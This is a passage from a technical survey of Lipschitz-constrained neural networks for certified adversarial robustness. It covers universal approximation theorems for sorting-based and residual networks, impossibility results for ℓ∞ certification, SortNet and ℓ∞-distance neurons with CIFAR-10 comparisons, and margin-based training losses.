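The smaller LipNeXt model has almost 12 times as many parameters as BRONet and takes 15% less time per epoch. Part of this advantage comes from using 16-bit numbers, which these processors handle much faster, but whether a model can use them depends on its design. LiResNet's calculations occasionally overflowed in 16 bits, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which current software doesn't support at low precision. LipNeXt uses only real matrix multiplications and shifts, apart from one decomposition per matrix each epoch.

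## Which Lipschitz functions these networks can approximate

Sorting lets a norm-constrained network compute functions such as |x| without reducing their slope. Whether these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function depends on which norm constrains the weights.

A class of networks is universal for 1-Lipschitz functions if, for every such function and every tolerance ε, it contains a 1-Lipschitz network that differs from the function by less than ε at every input. The inputs must come from a closed and bounded set. Images meet this condition because their pixel values are limited.

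The classical universal approximation theorems of Cybenko (1989) and Hornik (1991) show that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a compact set. They don't establish which functions a Lipschitz-constrained network can approximate, because the constructions typically have large Lipschitz constants, as Anil and colleagues point out. For example, a network can approximate f(x) = x between 0 and 1 by a staircase of 100 steps, each produced by one S-shaped unit. The staircase stays within about 0.01 of the function, but each step is nearly vertical, so the network's Lipschitz constant is large. Dividing the output by that constant would make the network 1-Lipschitz, but would also flatten the staircase almost to zero.

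### Combining maxima and minima

Anil and colleagues took a different route and proved a restricted version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximating continuous functions. According to their lemma, a set of 1-Lipschitz functions is universal if it meets two conditions:

- It is a lattice: if f and g are in the set, so are max(f, g) and min(f, g), taken input by input.
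- It separates points: for any two different inputs x and y, and any two numbers a and b that differ by no more than the distance between x and y, some function in the set equals a at x and b at y.

The proof approximates the target function g by combining functions that each match it at only two inputs. It uses points p₁, …, p_N chosen so that every input is less than ε/2 from one of them. For each pair of points, it takes from the set a function fᵢⱼ that equals g at both pᵢ and pⱼ. Two 1-Lipschitz functions that agree at a point differ by less than ε at any input less than ε/2 from it, because each changes by less than ε/2 over that distance.

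For each i, let Fᵢ be the minimum of fᵢⱼ over all j. Near each point pⱼ, at least one of these functions is below g + ε, so Fᵢ is below g + ε everywhere. Fᵢ equals g at pᵢ, so it stays above g − ε near pᵢ. The maximum of F₁, …, F_N is therefore within ε of g at every input. For a function on the unit square and ε = 0.1, a grid of 15 × 15 points is fine enough, and the construction combines 225 × 224, or 50,400, functions.

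Theorem 3 of the same paper applies the lemma to MaxMin networks with one output. If the ℓ2 norm measures the input, the theorem limits two different quantities:

- In the first weight matrix, no row may be longer than 1. The length of the longest row is a mixed norm, which compares the ℓ2 length of the input with the largest coordinate of the output.
- In every later matrix, the absolute values in each row may add up to at most 1. This is the ℓ∞ norm of the matrix.

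Under these limits, every unit is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input, because no operation in the network can push the slope above 1. Each first-layer unit is the inner product of the input with a weight row of length at most 1, plus a bias. MaxMin returns the larger or smaller of two such functions, and each later unit is a weighted sum whose weights' absolute values add up to at most 1.

These networks separate points because a linear function that changes from a to b along the line from x to y has a slope of at most 1. To show that they form a lattice, take two networks that compute f and g and run them side by side. Stacking their first matrices adds rows but doesn't change any row's norm. In the later layers, a block-diagonal matrix keeps the two networks separate, and the extra zeros leave the row sums unchanged. If one network has fewer layers, identity matrices can make up the difference,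 since sorting a sorted pair leaves it unchanged. The combined network ends with the pair (f(x), g(x)). MaxMin sorts it, and a final row (1, 0) or (0, 1) selects the maximum or the minimum.

### Where the proof fails for spectral norms

Networks with ℓ2 certificates usually limit the spectral norm of every matrix instead, and stacking matrices can break that limit. For example, stacking two copies of the row (1, 0) gives a matrix whose rows both have length 1 but whose spectral norm is √2.

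If f and g both rise with slope 1 in the same direction, the pair (f, g) moves √2 times as far as the input, so no chain of 1-Lipschitz layers can carry both functions unscaled. Dividing them by √2 satisfies the Lipschitz constraint, but the network then outputs max(f, g)/√2. With N functions side by side, the output can shrink by a factor of up to √N, which is about 224 for the 50,400 functions on the unit square.

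This means the construction fails, but it doesn't prove that spectral-norm networks aren't universal. The function |x| is the maximum of x and −x, and a MaxMin network with spectral norms of 1 computes it exactly. Other arrangements of layers might be able to approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. In experiments, Anil and colleagues found no function that such networks couldn't approximate, and they left the question open.

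### How many layers and units

Theorem 3 does not limit depth. Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019), in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*, proved that three weight layers are enough if the network uses FullSort and both the weights and the distances are measured in ℓ∞. Their proof uses the known result that any continuous piecewise-linear function can be written as the minimum of several maxima, each taken over a suitable group of its linear pieces.

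The first layer computes all the linear pieces and adds a different large bias to each group, so that FullSort sorts each group separately. The second layer selects the largest value from each group and removes the biases. FullSort then sorts these maxima, and the last layer selects the smallest.

Cohen and colleagues then use the lemma to show that such functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Their printed proof of point separation contains an error, because some of its linear functions are too steep in ℓ∞. For example, it uses a function with slope 2 for the points (1, 1) and (0, 0). The proof works if it uses only the coordinate in which the two points differ most.

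Two layers are probably not enough to approximate every Lipschitz function. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, two-layer FullSort networks failed to learn a simple roof-shaped surface made of three planes, but three-layer networks reproduced it. A two-layer network sorts only once and then applies the same weights to the sorted values at every input. Cohen and colleagues note that this does not prove two layers are insufficient.

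*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau, 2021) shows that MaxMin networks, which sort units in pairs, can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise-linear function exactly, using the same norms as Theorem 3. If the function has m linear pieces on convex regions, a network with 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 layers and at most 3m² + m − 1 hidden units is enough. For 32 pieces, this means 11 layers and at most 3,103 hidden units.

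The number of units actually needed may be far lower. For a function of one variable with m pieces, the proven lower bound is (e/2) · ln m units, which is only 5 units for 32 pieces.

They tested such a function with networks of width 50. At a depth of 20, with about a thousand hidden units, the fit was almost perfect. They trained the networks with Björck orthonormalization and wrote that this enforces the theorem's norm constraints, but it doesn't, because an orthogonal matrix can have an ℓ∞ norm above 1. The experiment therefore provides some evidence for the spectral-norm case, which the theorem doesn't cover.

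Larger groups reduce the depth. For 64 pieces on convex regions, 13 layers are enough with pairs and 5 with groups of eight. Tanielian and colleagues report that larger groups also reduce the number of units, to (m² − 1)/(k − 1) for m pieces and groups of k, but their formula counts each group as a single unit. For 64 pieces and groups of 64, it gives 65 units, although a three-layer network has two hidden layers with at least 64 units each.

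For functions that are not piecewise linear, the size depends on the tolerance ε and the number of input dimensions d. Tanielian and colleagues proved that a network with on the order of

(2√d/ε)^(d²)

units can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on the unit cube. Apart from a constant factor, this is 640,000 for ε = 0.1 in two dimensions and about 7 × 10¹³ in three.

The proof of the lemma gives a smaller bound on network size in three or more dimensions. A grid needs about (√d/ε)^d points, and the construction uses one linear function for each ordered pair of points. A MaxMin network that compares these functions two at a time needs roughly two units per function, so its size is on the order of (√d/ε)^(2d). For ε = 0.1, this is about 70 million units in three dimensions and about 10³⁰ in ten. It is far larger for MNIST images, which have 784 dimensions.

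The Lipschitz constraint is not the main reason for this growth. For unconstrained ReLU networks, Tanielian and colleagues cite a bound proportional to ln(1/ε)/ε^d, which is also exponential in the number of dimensions. All these figures are upper bounds that cover the most irregular 1-Lipschitz functions, and a function that separates handwritten digits may be much simpler.

### Residual networks with ReLU

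Universality doesn't require sorting activations. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) reports that Neumayer and colleagues proved that networks with learned linear splines as activations are as expressive as the GroupSort networks of Theorem 3. It also shows that even ReLU is enough if the network is residual.

They use a layer of the same kind as CPL,

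x − τ · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

where W has a spectral norm of at most 1 and τ is between 0 and 2. With τ = 2, no bias and the single row W = (−1, 1)/√2, the layer turns a pair (a, b) into

(a + ReLU(b − a), b − ReLU(b − a)),

which is (max(a, b), min(a, b)). For the pair (2, 5), ReLU returns 3, and the layer's output is (5, 2). One ReLU unit and a residual path therefore do the work of MaxMin.

The earlier theorem on norm-constrained ReLU networks covers only plain chains of layers, so this doesn't contradict it. In the residual layer, the original pair bypasses ReLU, which is used only to compute the correction. The layer's Jacobian is the identity when the ReLU unit is off and swaps the two values when it is on, so every gradient keeps its length, as with MaxMin.

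Murari and colleagues proved that networks of these layers, with unlimited width and depth, are universal in ℓ2 and can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise-linear function exactly. However, each network starts with a linear map Q that takes the input to a higher dimension, and the theorem doesn't limit the norm of Q. Instead, it covers only the networks that happen to be 1-Lipschitz as a whole.

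The stacking problem therefore now occurs in Q. Computing the maximum of N linear functions requires Q to have N rows of length up to 1, so its norm can be as large as √N. A certificate that multiplies the layer norms would then be too small by the same factor. Murari and colleagues note that practical versions of these networks give Q a norm of 1, and that their theorem doesn't prove those versions are universal. They suggest leaving Q free and penalizing gradients longer than 1 at sampled inputs, but this penalty doesn't guarantee a bound at other inputs.

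Brau and colleagues write that the residual term in CPL and SLL is sufficient for density (here, universality). This claim is too strong for networks in which Q has norm 1.

A further theorem of Murari and colleagues limits every weight matrix and fixes the width at d + 3. The hidden layer stores a copy of the d inputs and three single numbers. To compute a maximum of several minima, the network proceeds as follows:

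- It calculates one linear function from the copy of the input and compares it with the smallest value found so far.
- It keeps the smaller of the two and repeats the step with the next linear function.
- When a minimum is complete, it compares the result with the largest minimum so far, which it has stored in the third number.

For MNIST, the width would be only 787, but the number of layers grows with the number of linear functions. As in Theorem 3, the norm limits make each stored number a 1-Lipschitz function of the input, although the hidden layer as a whole can have a larger Lipschitz constant. The certificate is still valid because the output is a single number with its own proven Lipschitz bound.

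In 2019, Anil and colleagues left open whether plain GroupSort networks with a spectral norm of at most 1 in every layer are universal. None of these papers gives a proof or a counterexample. Cohen and colleagues work in ℓ∞, Tanielian and colleagues keep the mixed norm, and Murari and colleagues either leave one matrix unconstrained or measure the parts of each layer separately.

### One score for each class

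The theorems so far cover networks with one output, but a classifier needs a score for every class. If the ℓ∞ norm is used for both inputs and outputs, a vector-valued function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each of its coordinates is. Anil and colleagues could therefore extend their theorem to networks with several outputs by treating each coordinate separately.

In ℓ2, the limit applies to the coordinates jointly, so a function can exceed it even if every coordinate stays within it. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues listed the ℓ2 case for vector-valued functions as unknown. Murari and colleagues partly answered the question by showing that their residual networks can come arbitrarily close to any vector-valued 1-Lipschitz function, but the networks that do so may themselves exceed the limit. Murari and colleagues leave enforcing it to future research.

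Certification does not need the missing theorem. If each class's score is 1-Lipschitz on its own, the certified radius is half the margin, and a separate single-output network for each class can compute such scores. Let the score for each class be the distance to the edge of that class's region, positive inside and negative outside. For an input at distance r from the decision boundary, the top score is r and the next highest is −r, so the margin is 2r and the certified radius is r, the true distance. Each score is 1-Lipschitz, so Theorem 3 guarantees MaxMin networks that approximate it to within ε. The certified radius is then at most ε smaller than the true distance.

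### Whether training finds these functions

The theorems show that suitable networks exist, but not that training will find them. On simple problems, training often finds a close approximation. Tanielian and colleagues trained networks on 100 noisy samples of the 1-Lipschitz function sin(15x)/15. GroupSort networks with orthonormal weights were more accurate than ReLU networks with or without that constraint. The unconstrained ReLU networks fitted the noise and reached a Lipschitz constant of about 2.7, while the constrained ones were less accurate than GroupSort because their slopes were much too small.

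On MNIST, Cohen and colleagues got their best ℓ∞ certificates from two-layer networks that sorted in groups of ten, although only the three-layer networks have been proven universal. They trained with a penalty on the product of the layer norms, which worked better for them than a fixed limit. They saw no signs of overfitting in any experiment, although overfitting would be expected if the networks could easily fit the training data. They concluded that the main difficulty was optimization.

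## Robustness when every input coordinate may change

Most of the certificates discussed so far cover perturbations with a bounded ℓ2 norm. Many studies of adversarial examples instead let the attacker change every pixel value by up to a small ε, which bounds the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm. A certificate for one norm gives only a weak guarantee when converted to the other.

If each of an input's d coordinates changes by at most ε, the squared changes add up to at most dε², so the perturbation's ℓ2 length is at most √d · ε. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore covers all ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to r/√d. Luo and colleagues allow different norms for input and output. In their notation, a network with an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of L has a constant of at most √d · L from ℓ∞ to ℓ2.

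A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so √d is about 55.4, and the customary ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 cover ℓ∞ radii of only 0.65/255, 1.3/255 and 1.95/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 73.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 therefore covers changes of less than one brightness level in each coordinate. Papers on ℓ∞ robustness usually test CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255. Covering 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, about four times the largest customary radius.

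Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to ℓ2 is no better, since an ℓ∞ radius of ε guarantees only an ℓ2 radius of ε when a perturbation may lie entirely in one coordinate. The ℓ∞ radii that randomized smoothing can usefully certify also shrink in proportion to 1/√d, according to proofs cited in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022).

### Limiting each row of the weights

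A linear layer's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is its largest row sum of absolute values, because an attacker can shift every input of a unit in whichever direction raises the unit's output. Anil and colleagues kept each row's sum at or below 1 by moving the row to the closest permitted one after every training step. The method subtracts the same amount from every weight's absolute value and sets a weight to zero if it would change sign. For example, the absolute values in the row (0.9, −0.5, 0.1) sum to 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives the row (0.7, −0.3, 0), whose absolute values sum to 1.

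The ℓ∞ constraint slightly reduced clean accuracy even on MNIST. In a comparison of three-layer classifiers, those with MaxMin had a test error of 2.28% under the ℓ∞ constraint and 1.25% with orthogonal weights.

A separate robustness experiment in 2019 used MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units and a Lipschitz constant of K = 1000. The loss penalized an image whenever the true class's score didn't exceed every other score by at least K · a, where a was 0.1 or 0.3. The large K is only a choice of scale and doesn't affect the certified radii.

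They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in many small steps to make the prediction worse while keeping the image within ε of the original. The table gives the test errors. The last two networks were trained on attacked images, which provides no certificate of robustness.

| Network | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MaxMin | 1.5% | 100% | 100% |
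| ReLU, a = 0.1 | 6.2% | 89.7% | 100% |
| MaxMin, a = 0.1 | 1.9% | 44.4% | 99.8% |
| ReLU, a = 0.3 | 16.9% | 70.3% | 100% |
| MaxMin, a = 0.3 | 5.3% | 24.4% | 77.7% |
| Trained on attacks up to 0.1 | 1.0% | 17.9% | 100% |
| Trained on attacks up to 0.15 | 1.4% | 15.1% | 99.7% |

MaxMin did much better than ReLU under the same constraint, with and without an attack. At ε = 0.3, only the MaxMin network with the larger margin still classified a substantial share of the images correctly.

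Anil and colleagues also plotted a certified lower bound on accuracy. They describe using a margin threshold of Kε, which is half the correct 2Kε. If their code matches this description, each point on the curve is valid only at half the ε shown. The training targets have the same problem, because a margin of K · 0.3 certifies a radius of 0.15.

The error may have carried over into later comparisons. Zhang and colleagues list the 2019 MaxMin network with certified accuracies of 79% at ε = 0.1 and 2% at ε = 0.3. They give no training time for it, which suggests that they took the accuracies from the 2019 paper. In that case, the 79% would hold only at ε = 0.05.

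### Why activations on single units fall short

In ℓ2, taking the absolute value of single units is as expressive as MaxMin. Zhang and colleagues proved that in ℓ∞ no activation on single units is enough, even with only two inputs. Their results cover what they call standard Lipschitz networks, which are plain chains of layers that meet two conditions:

- the absolute values in each row of every weight matrix add up to at most 1,
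- every activation is 1-Lipschitz and acts on one unit at a time.

The activations may be ReLU, the absolute value, an N-activation or a learned spline, and the network may have any width and depth.

The test data are the corners of a d-dimensional cube, where each coordinate is 0 or 1. Any two corners are exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞, so a 1-Lipschitz function can separate any two classes of corners with a certified radius of 1/2. One such function scores each class as minus the distance from the input to the nearest example of that class.

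Some labeling rules depend only on how many coordinates are 1, such as OR (at least one), AND (all of them) and XOR (an odd number). Zhang and colleagues proved that for every such rule, except the two that give all corners the same label, there is a set of corners on which no standard Lipschitz network achieves a certified radius above 1/(2d) for every example.

The smallest case is OR with two inputs. The corner (0, 0) has label 0, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have label 1.

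- Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes a first-layer unit by at most |w₁|, and moving to (0, 1) changes it by at most |w₂|. The two changes add up to at most 1, because |w₁| + |w₂| does.
- A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of such units, with weights whose absolute values also add up to at most 1. Its two changes therefore add up to at most 1 as well, and so do those of every later unit, including each class score.
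- The two scores together have at most 2 units of change for the two moves. On one of the moves, they change by at most 1 in total.
- That move has to turn a lead for class 0 into a lead for class 1. If both leads were larger than 1/2, the scores would have to change by more than 1.

At least one corner therefore has a margin of at most 1/2 and a certified radius of at most 1/4. With d inputs, the same allowance is divided among d moves, so the bound on the radius becomes 1/(2d). For 3,072 inputs, that bound is about 0.04 of a brightness step.

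The theorem limits the certificate, but the network's actual robustness can be greater. A standard Lipschitz network can compute max(x₁, x₂)/2 as the average of (x₁ + x₂)/2 and |x₁ − x₂|/2. If the score is max(x₁, x₂)/2 − 1/4 for class 1 and the negative of this for class 0, the decision boundary lies where the larger input is 1/2. The boundary is 1/2 away from every corner in the example, which is the best possible distance. But the network's slope is too small, as with |x|/2, so the margin at each corner is only 1/2 and the certificate covers a radius of 1/4.

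Zhang and colleagues suggest that the theorem explains poor ℓ∞ results on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. This explanation is plausible, but it remains unproven because recognizing a digit rarely depends on whether a single pixel is on.

### The k-th largest value

On the corners of the cube, OR equals the largest coordinate and AND equals the smallest. More generally, the k-th largest value, called an order statistic, is 1 if at least k coordinates are 1, and 0 otherwise. This value is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, because shifting every coordinate by at most ε can't move the k-th largest value by more than ε.

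The second impossibility result concerns approximating these functions. For every k, every d ≥ 2 and every standard Lipschitz network with one output, there is an input with coordinates between 0 and 1 at which the network misses the k-th largest value by at least

1/2 − 1/(2d).

For the maximum of two inputs, the network's largest error is at least 1/4. One of the two moves from (0, 0) changes the network's output by at most 1/2, but it changes the maximum by 1. The errors at the two ends of that move therefore add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4. For 3,072 inputs, the lower bound rises to 0.4998, so the network can do at most slightly better than one that always outputs 1/2, whose error never exceeds 0.5.

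This answered a question that Neumayer and colleagues had left open. They had found activations with three linear pieces that can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable, and asked whether the same is possible for several variables. It isn't possible for ℓ∞. The result also means that preserving the gradient's norm isn't sufficient in ℓ∞, since the absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0.

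MaxMin escapes the limit because max(x₁, x₂) rises by 1 on both moves from (0, 0), so the two changes add up to 2. Each MaxMin layer can double the total, and d inputs require about log₂ d doublings. Zhang and colleagues proved that a MaxMin network with M weight layers still misses some order statistic values by at least

1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a network needs at least 11 weight layers before this bound disappears. The 2019 networks had four, so at some inputs their output must differ from the largest pixel value by at least 0.495. A number of layers proportional to log d is also enough, because there are sorting circuits of that depth built from pairwise comparisons.

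Arbitrary rules on the corners of the cube can require a depth proportional to d. On this task, a MaxMin network can do no more than a circuit whose gates have at most two inputs. Such a circuit with M layers and one output has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates, but most rules need on the order of 2^d/d gates. These results are consistent with the universality of MaxMin networks in ℓ∞ because universality allows unlimited depth.

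### Units that measure distance

FullSort computes every order statistic in one layer but is hard to train. Zhang and several co-authors had proposed a different solution in 2021, the ℓ∞-distance neuron. Its output is

‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between any input and the corresponding entry of w, plus a bias. No weight multiplies the input, so w can take any value without affecting the Lipschitz constant. By the triangle inequality, moving x by ε changes the distance to w by at most ε.

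Such a unit can compute a maximum. For the inputs (0.2, 0.7) and w = (−1, −1), the differences are 1.2 and 1.7. The unit takes the larger difference and adds a bias of −1, which gives 0.7, the larger input. The same w and b work for all inputs above −1. If an entry of w is a large positive number, the unit uses the negative of that input instead.

Two layers are enough for any order statistic on a bounded set of inputs. For example, the second largest of three values is

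max(min(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₃), min(x₂, x₃)).

The first layer computes each minimum with its sign reversed by taking the maximum of the negated inputs. The second layer negates these results and takes their maximum. The number of units can be enormous. For example, the median of d values needs one first-layer unit for every choice of half the inputs. Deeper networks can avoid this by sorting in stages.

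### SortNet and its random shortcut

SortNet, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, includes both GroupSort and ℓ∞-distance networks as special cases. Each unit adds its own bias vector to the inputs, applies an activation σ, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and takes a weighted sum:

w · sort(σ(x + b)), where the absolute values in w add up to at most 1.

With σ(x) = |x| and all the weight on the largest value, this is an ℓ∞-distance neuron.

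Because every unit has its own biases, every unit has to sort its inputs separately, which is expensive with thousands of units. Zhang and colleagues therefore fixed the weights at

wᵢ = (1 − ρ) · ρ^(i−1),

where ρ is between 0 and 1, so each sorted value gets ρ times the weight of the one before it. With these weights, training can replace sorting by a random choice. It keeps each value with probability 1 − ρ, sets the others to zero and takes the maximum. On average, this gives exactly the weighted sum, provided no value is negative, which the absolute value ensures.

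For the values 5, 3 and 2 with ρ = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the weighted sum is 2.5 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 3.5. In the random version, the maximum is 5 if 5 stays (probability 0.5), 3 if 5 drops out and 3 stays (probability 0.25), and 2 if only 2 stays (probability 0.125). The average maximum is also 3.5.

The method also reduces computation because the network can skip the dropped values. Groups of 32 images share each random choice to use graphics processors efficiently. Certification requires the exact sorted sum because an estimate that is right only on average doesn't give a guarantee.

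### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues compared these networks with ordinary networks trained with interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP starts with the range that each pixel value can take under attack and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. Training then improves the worst scores within these ranges.

The ranges can be too wide because IBP ignores dependencies between units. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between −ε and ε, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2ε and 2ε. IBP therefore bounds their sum by 4ε, although the sum is 2x₁ and can't exceed 2ε. The variant CROWN-IBP adds tighter linear bounds during training.

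The table shows their 2022 results at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. These figures don't establish which approach leads in 2026.

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Clean | Under PGD attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2018 version | 19.0 | 50.99% | 31.27% | 29.19% |
| IBP, 2021 version | 70.4 | 48.94% | not given | 34.97% |
| CROWN-IBP, better of two versions | 45.0 | 46.29% | 35.69% | 33.38% |
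| ℓ∞-distance network, 2021 | 19.7 | 56.80% | 36.19% | 33.30% |
| ℓ∞-distance network, 2022 training | 18.9 | 54.30% | 41.84% | 40.06% |
| SortNet | 14.0 | 54.84% | 41.50% | 40.39% |

SortNet trained faster than the best interval method, and its certified accuracy was 5.4 points higher. Most of that lead came from an earlier improvement in training ℓ∞-distance networks, which had raised their certified accuracy by 6.8 points. SortNet added only 0.33 points, or 33 test images, over the retrained ℓ∞-distance network at this radius. At 2/255 the difference was larger, 56.67% against 54.12%.

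The looseness of the certificate explains little of the remaining error. SortNet classified 41.50% of the images correctly under attack and certified 40.39%, so a tighter certificate for the same network could add at most 1.1 points. More of the error comes from low clean accuracy, which was only 54.84%.

At 2/255, the COLT method certified 60.5% of the test set, more than any Lipschitz network in the comparison, but certification took about 28 hours, compared with eight seconds for SortNet. COLT's advantage disappeared at 8/255, where it certified 27.5%.

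For ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, Zhang and colleagues used a SortNet to extract features and a small ordinary network, certified with interval bounds, to assign the class. At a radius of 1/255, this model certified 9.02% of the images, compared with 8.73% for CROWN-IBP, and trained 22 times faster per epoch. A larger version certified 9.54%. The SortNet layers in these experiments were fully connected, and Zhang and colleagues left convolutional versions to future work.

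## Training for large margins

Constraining the norms of a network's layers is not enough to produce useful certificates. Dividing each weight matrix of an ordinary ReLU network by its spectral norm, and rescaling the biases to match, makes the network 1-Lipschitz, so its certificates are valid. But this also divides the scores by the product of the norms, which leaves the predictions unchanged and makes the certificates tiny.

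In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained a network whose layer norms multiply to 128. It classified 88.55% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but certified only 0.77% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Dividing its scores by 128 would make it 1-Lipschitz without changing either figure.

In training, the margin M is the true class's score minus the highest other score, so it is negative for a misclassified example. A correctly classified example is certified at radius ε if M exceeds √2 · Lε. Accuracy depends only on whether M is positive, so a margin of 0.001, which certifies a radius of only 0.0007, counts as much as a margin of 1. Training therefore has to reward larger margins.

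### Cross-entropy when scores cannot grow freely

Most classifiers train with the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the true class. With two classes, this equals log(1 + e^(−M)), where M is the true class's score minus the other class's score. An unconstrained network that already classifies every training example correctly can reduce the loss by multiplying all its scores by 10, without moving the decision boundary.

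In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) proved that if training drives the cross-entropy to zero, the network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit. This happens because the scores of two examples with different labels must move ever further apart while the distance between the examples stays the same. In their MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs, although validation accuracy stayed around 99%.

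A 1-Lipschitz network can't scale up its scores in this way, so its loss stays above zero. Suppose the true class leads nine equal rivals by 0.5. The certified radius is 0.354, but the softmax probability of the true class, p_y, is only 0.155. The gradient with respect to the true class's score has size 1 − p_y, or 0.845, compared with 0.9 for an example with a margin of zero. Because these gradients are almost equal, cross-entropy rewards a large average margin more than it rewards correcting mistakes.

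A temperature t changes this balance by dividing the scores before the softmax. A low temperature magnifies the differences between scores, so the loss concentrates on examples with small or negative margins. The softmax depends only on the ratio F/t, so training a 4-Lipschitz network at t = 1 is equivalent to training a 1-Lipschitz network at t = 1/4. In experiments by Chiron and colleagues, increasing the Lipschitz constant from 1 to 4 raised clean accuracy from 63.14% to 78.17% and certified accuracy from 55.89% to 62.12%.

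### Losses with a target margin

The hinge loss sets an explicit target m:

max(0, m − M), with m = √2 · Lε.

It rewards a larger margin until the example is certified at radius ε, and then stops.

According to Brau and colleagues, Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed a smooth version of this loss, to which Prach and Lampert added a temperature. It subtracts an offset m from the true class's score before computing the cross-entropy:

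−t · log p_y, with p = softmax((F − m · e_y)/t),

where e_y is 1 in position y and 0 elsewhere. The true class has to win despite this handicap. A typical offset is again √2 · Lε. The factor t in front keeps the gradient with respect to the true class's score at −(1 − p_y) for every temperature. As t approaches zero, the loss becomes the hinge loss. As t grows, the probabilities approach equality and every example receives nearly the same pull.

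In a two-class example with L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the target is about 0.2. The table gives the size of the gradient with respect to the true class's score.

| Loss | M = 0.1, not certified at ε | M = 0.5, certified at ε |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy with offset, t = 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy with offset, t = 1 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The hinge loss has zero gradient on the certified example. At t = 1, the cross-entropy gradient on it is still about 80% as large as on the uncertified one. This can raise the certified example's radius well beyond ε, but it gives less relative weight to examples that are not yet certified. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy.

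GloRo, a method from 2021 for training "globally robust" networks, adds an extra class that stands for "not certified". Its score is

F_⊥ = (highest score apart from the predicted class's) + √2 · Lε.

For the scores 2.1 and 1.6 with L = 1, the extra class's score F_⊥ is 1.8 at ε = 36/255. This is below 2.1, so the input is certified. At ε = 108/255, F_⊥ rises to 2.2 and the input is not certified. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all C + 1 scores. No example has the extra class as its label, so lowering F_⊥ relative to the true class's score reduces the loss. GloRo estimates L from the layer norms instead of fixing it. Because F_⊥ depends on L, the gradient also pushes the norms down.

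EMMA (efficient margin maximization), from 2023, allows a different offset for each competing class. Its general form is

−log [exp(F_y) / (exp(F_y) + Σ exp(F_j + m_j))],

where the sum runs over all classes j other than y. Separate offsets make sense because some score differences change faster than others. If F_y − F_j has Lipschitz constant L_yj, certification against class j requires a lead of L_yj · ε, which can be much less than √2 · Lε for two similar classes. EMMA also adjusts the offsets to the current example. Descriptions of the adjustment differ: Brau and colleagues write that the offset depends on the runner-up class, while Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, describe a change to every score except the true class's.

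### Dividing up a limited margin

No network can give every training example an arbitrarily large certified radius. If two examples from different classes are a distance d apart, their radii can sum to at most d, because otherwise some point between them would have to be assigned both labels. The loss therefore also determines which examples get the available margin.

Singla and colleagues added a reward for margin, called certificate regularization, to the cross-entropy:

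cross-entropy − γ · max(M, 0).

Lai and colleagues criticize this term because its gradient jumps at M = 0 and, when plotted against p_y, grows without limit as p_y approaches 1. The unlimited growth comes from their choice of variable. Backpropagation starts from the scores, and the term's gradient with respect to the true class's score is −γ for every positive margin. The term therefore rewards increasing a very large margin as much as increasing one that is barely positive.

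Their alternative, the logit annealing loss, multiplies the cross-entropy with offset by a factor that shrinks as the example becomes easier:

−t · (1 − p_y)^β · log p_y.

The probabilities again include the offset. Lai and colleagues use t = 0.75, m = 2 and β = 5 for BRONet, their network of block reflector layers. An offset of 2 corresponds to a radius of 1.41, ten times the smallest customary test radius. The gradient with respect to the true class's score now has size

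(1 − p_y)^β · (1 − p_y + β · p_y · log(1/p_y)).

With two classes and these settings, annealing changes the gradient as follows:

| Margin | Without annealing | With annealing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The annealed loss pulls harder on examples with small margins and has almost no pull on those with a margin of 2. With more classes, the pull starts to fade at a larger margin. If the nine other classes all have equal scores, p_y is 0.1 at a margin of 2, and the pull is 1.21, slightly stronger than the 1.13 at a margin of zero. The annealing therefore depends on most of the other classes scoring far below the runner-up.

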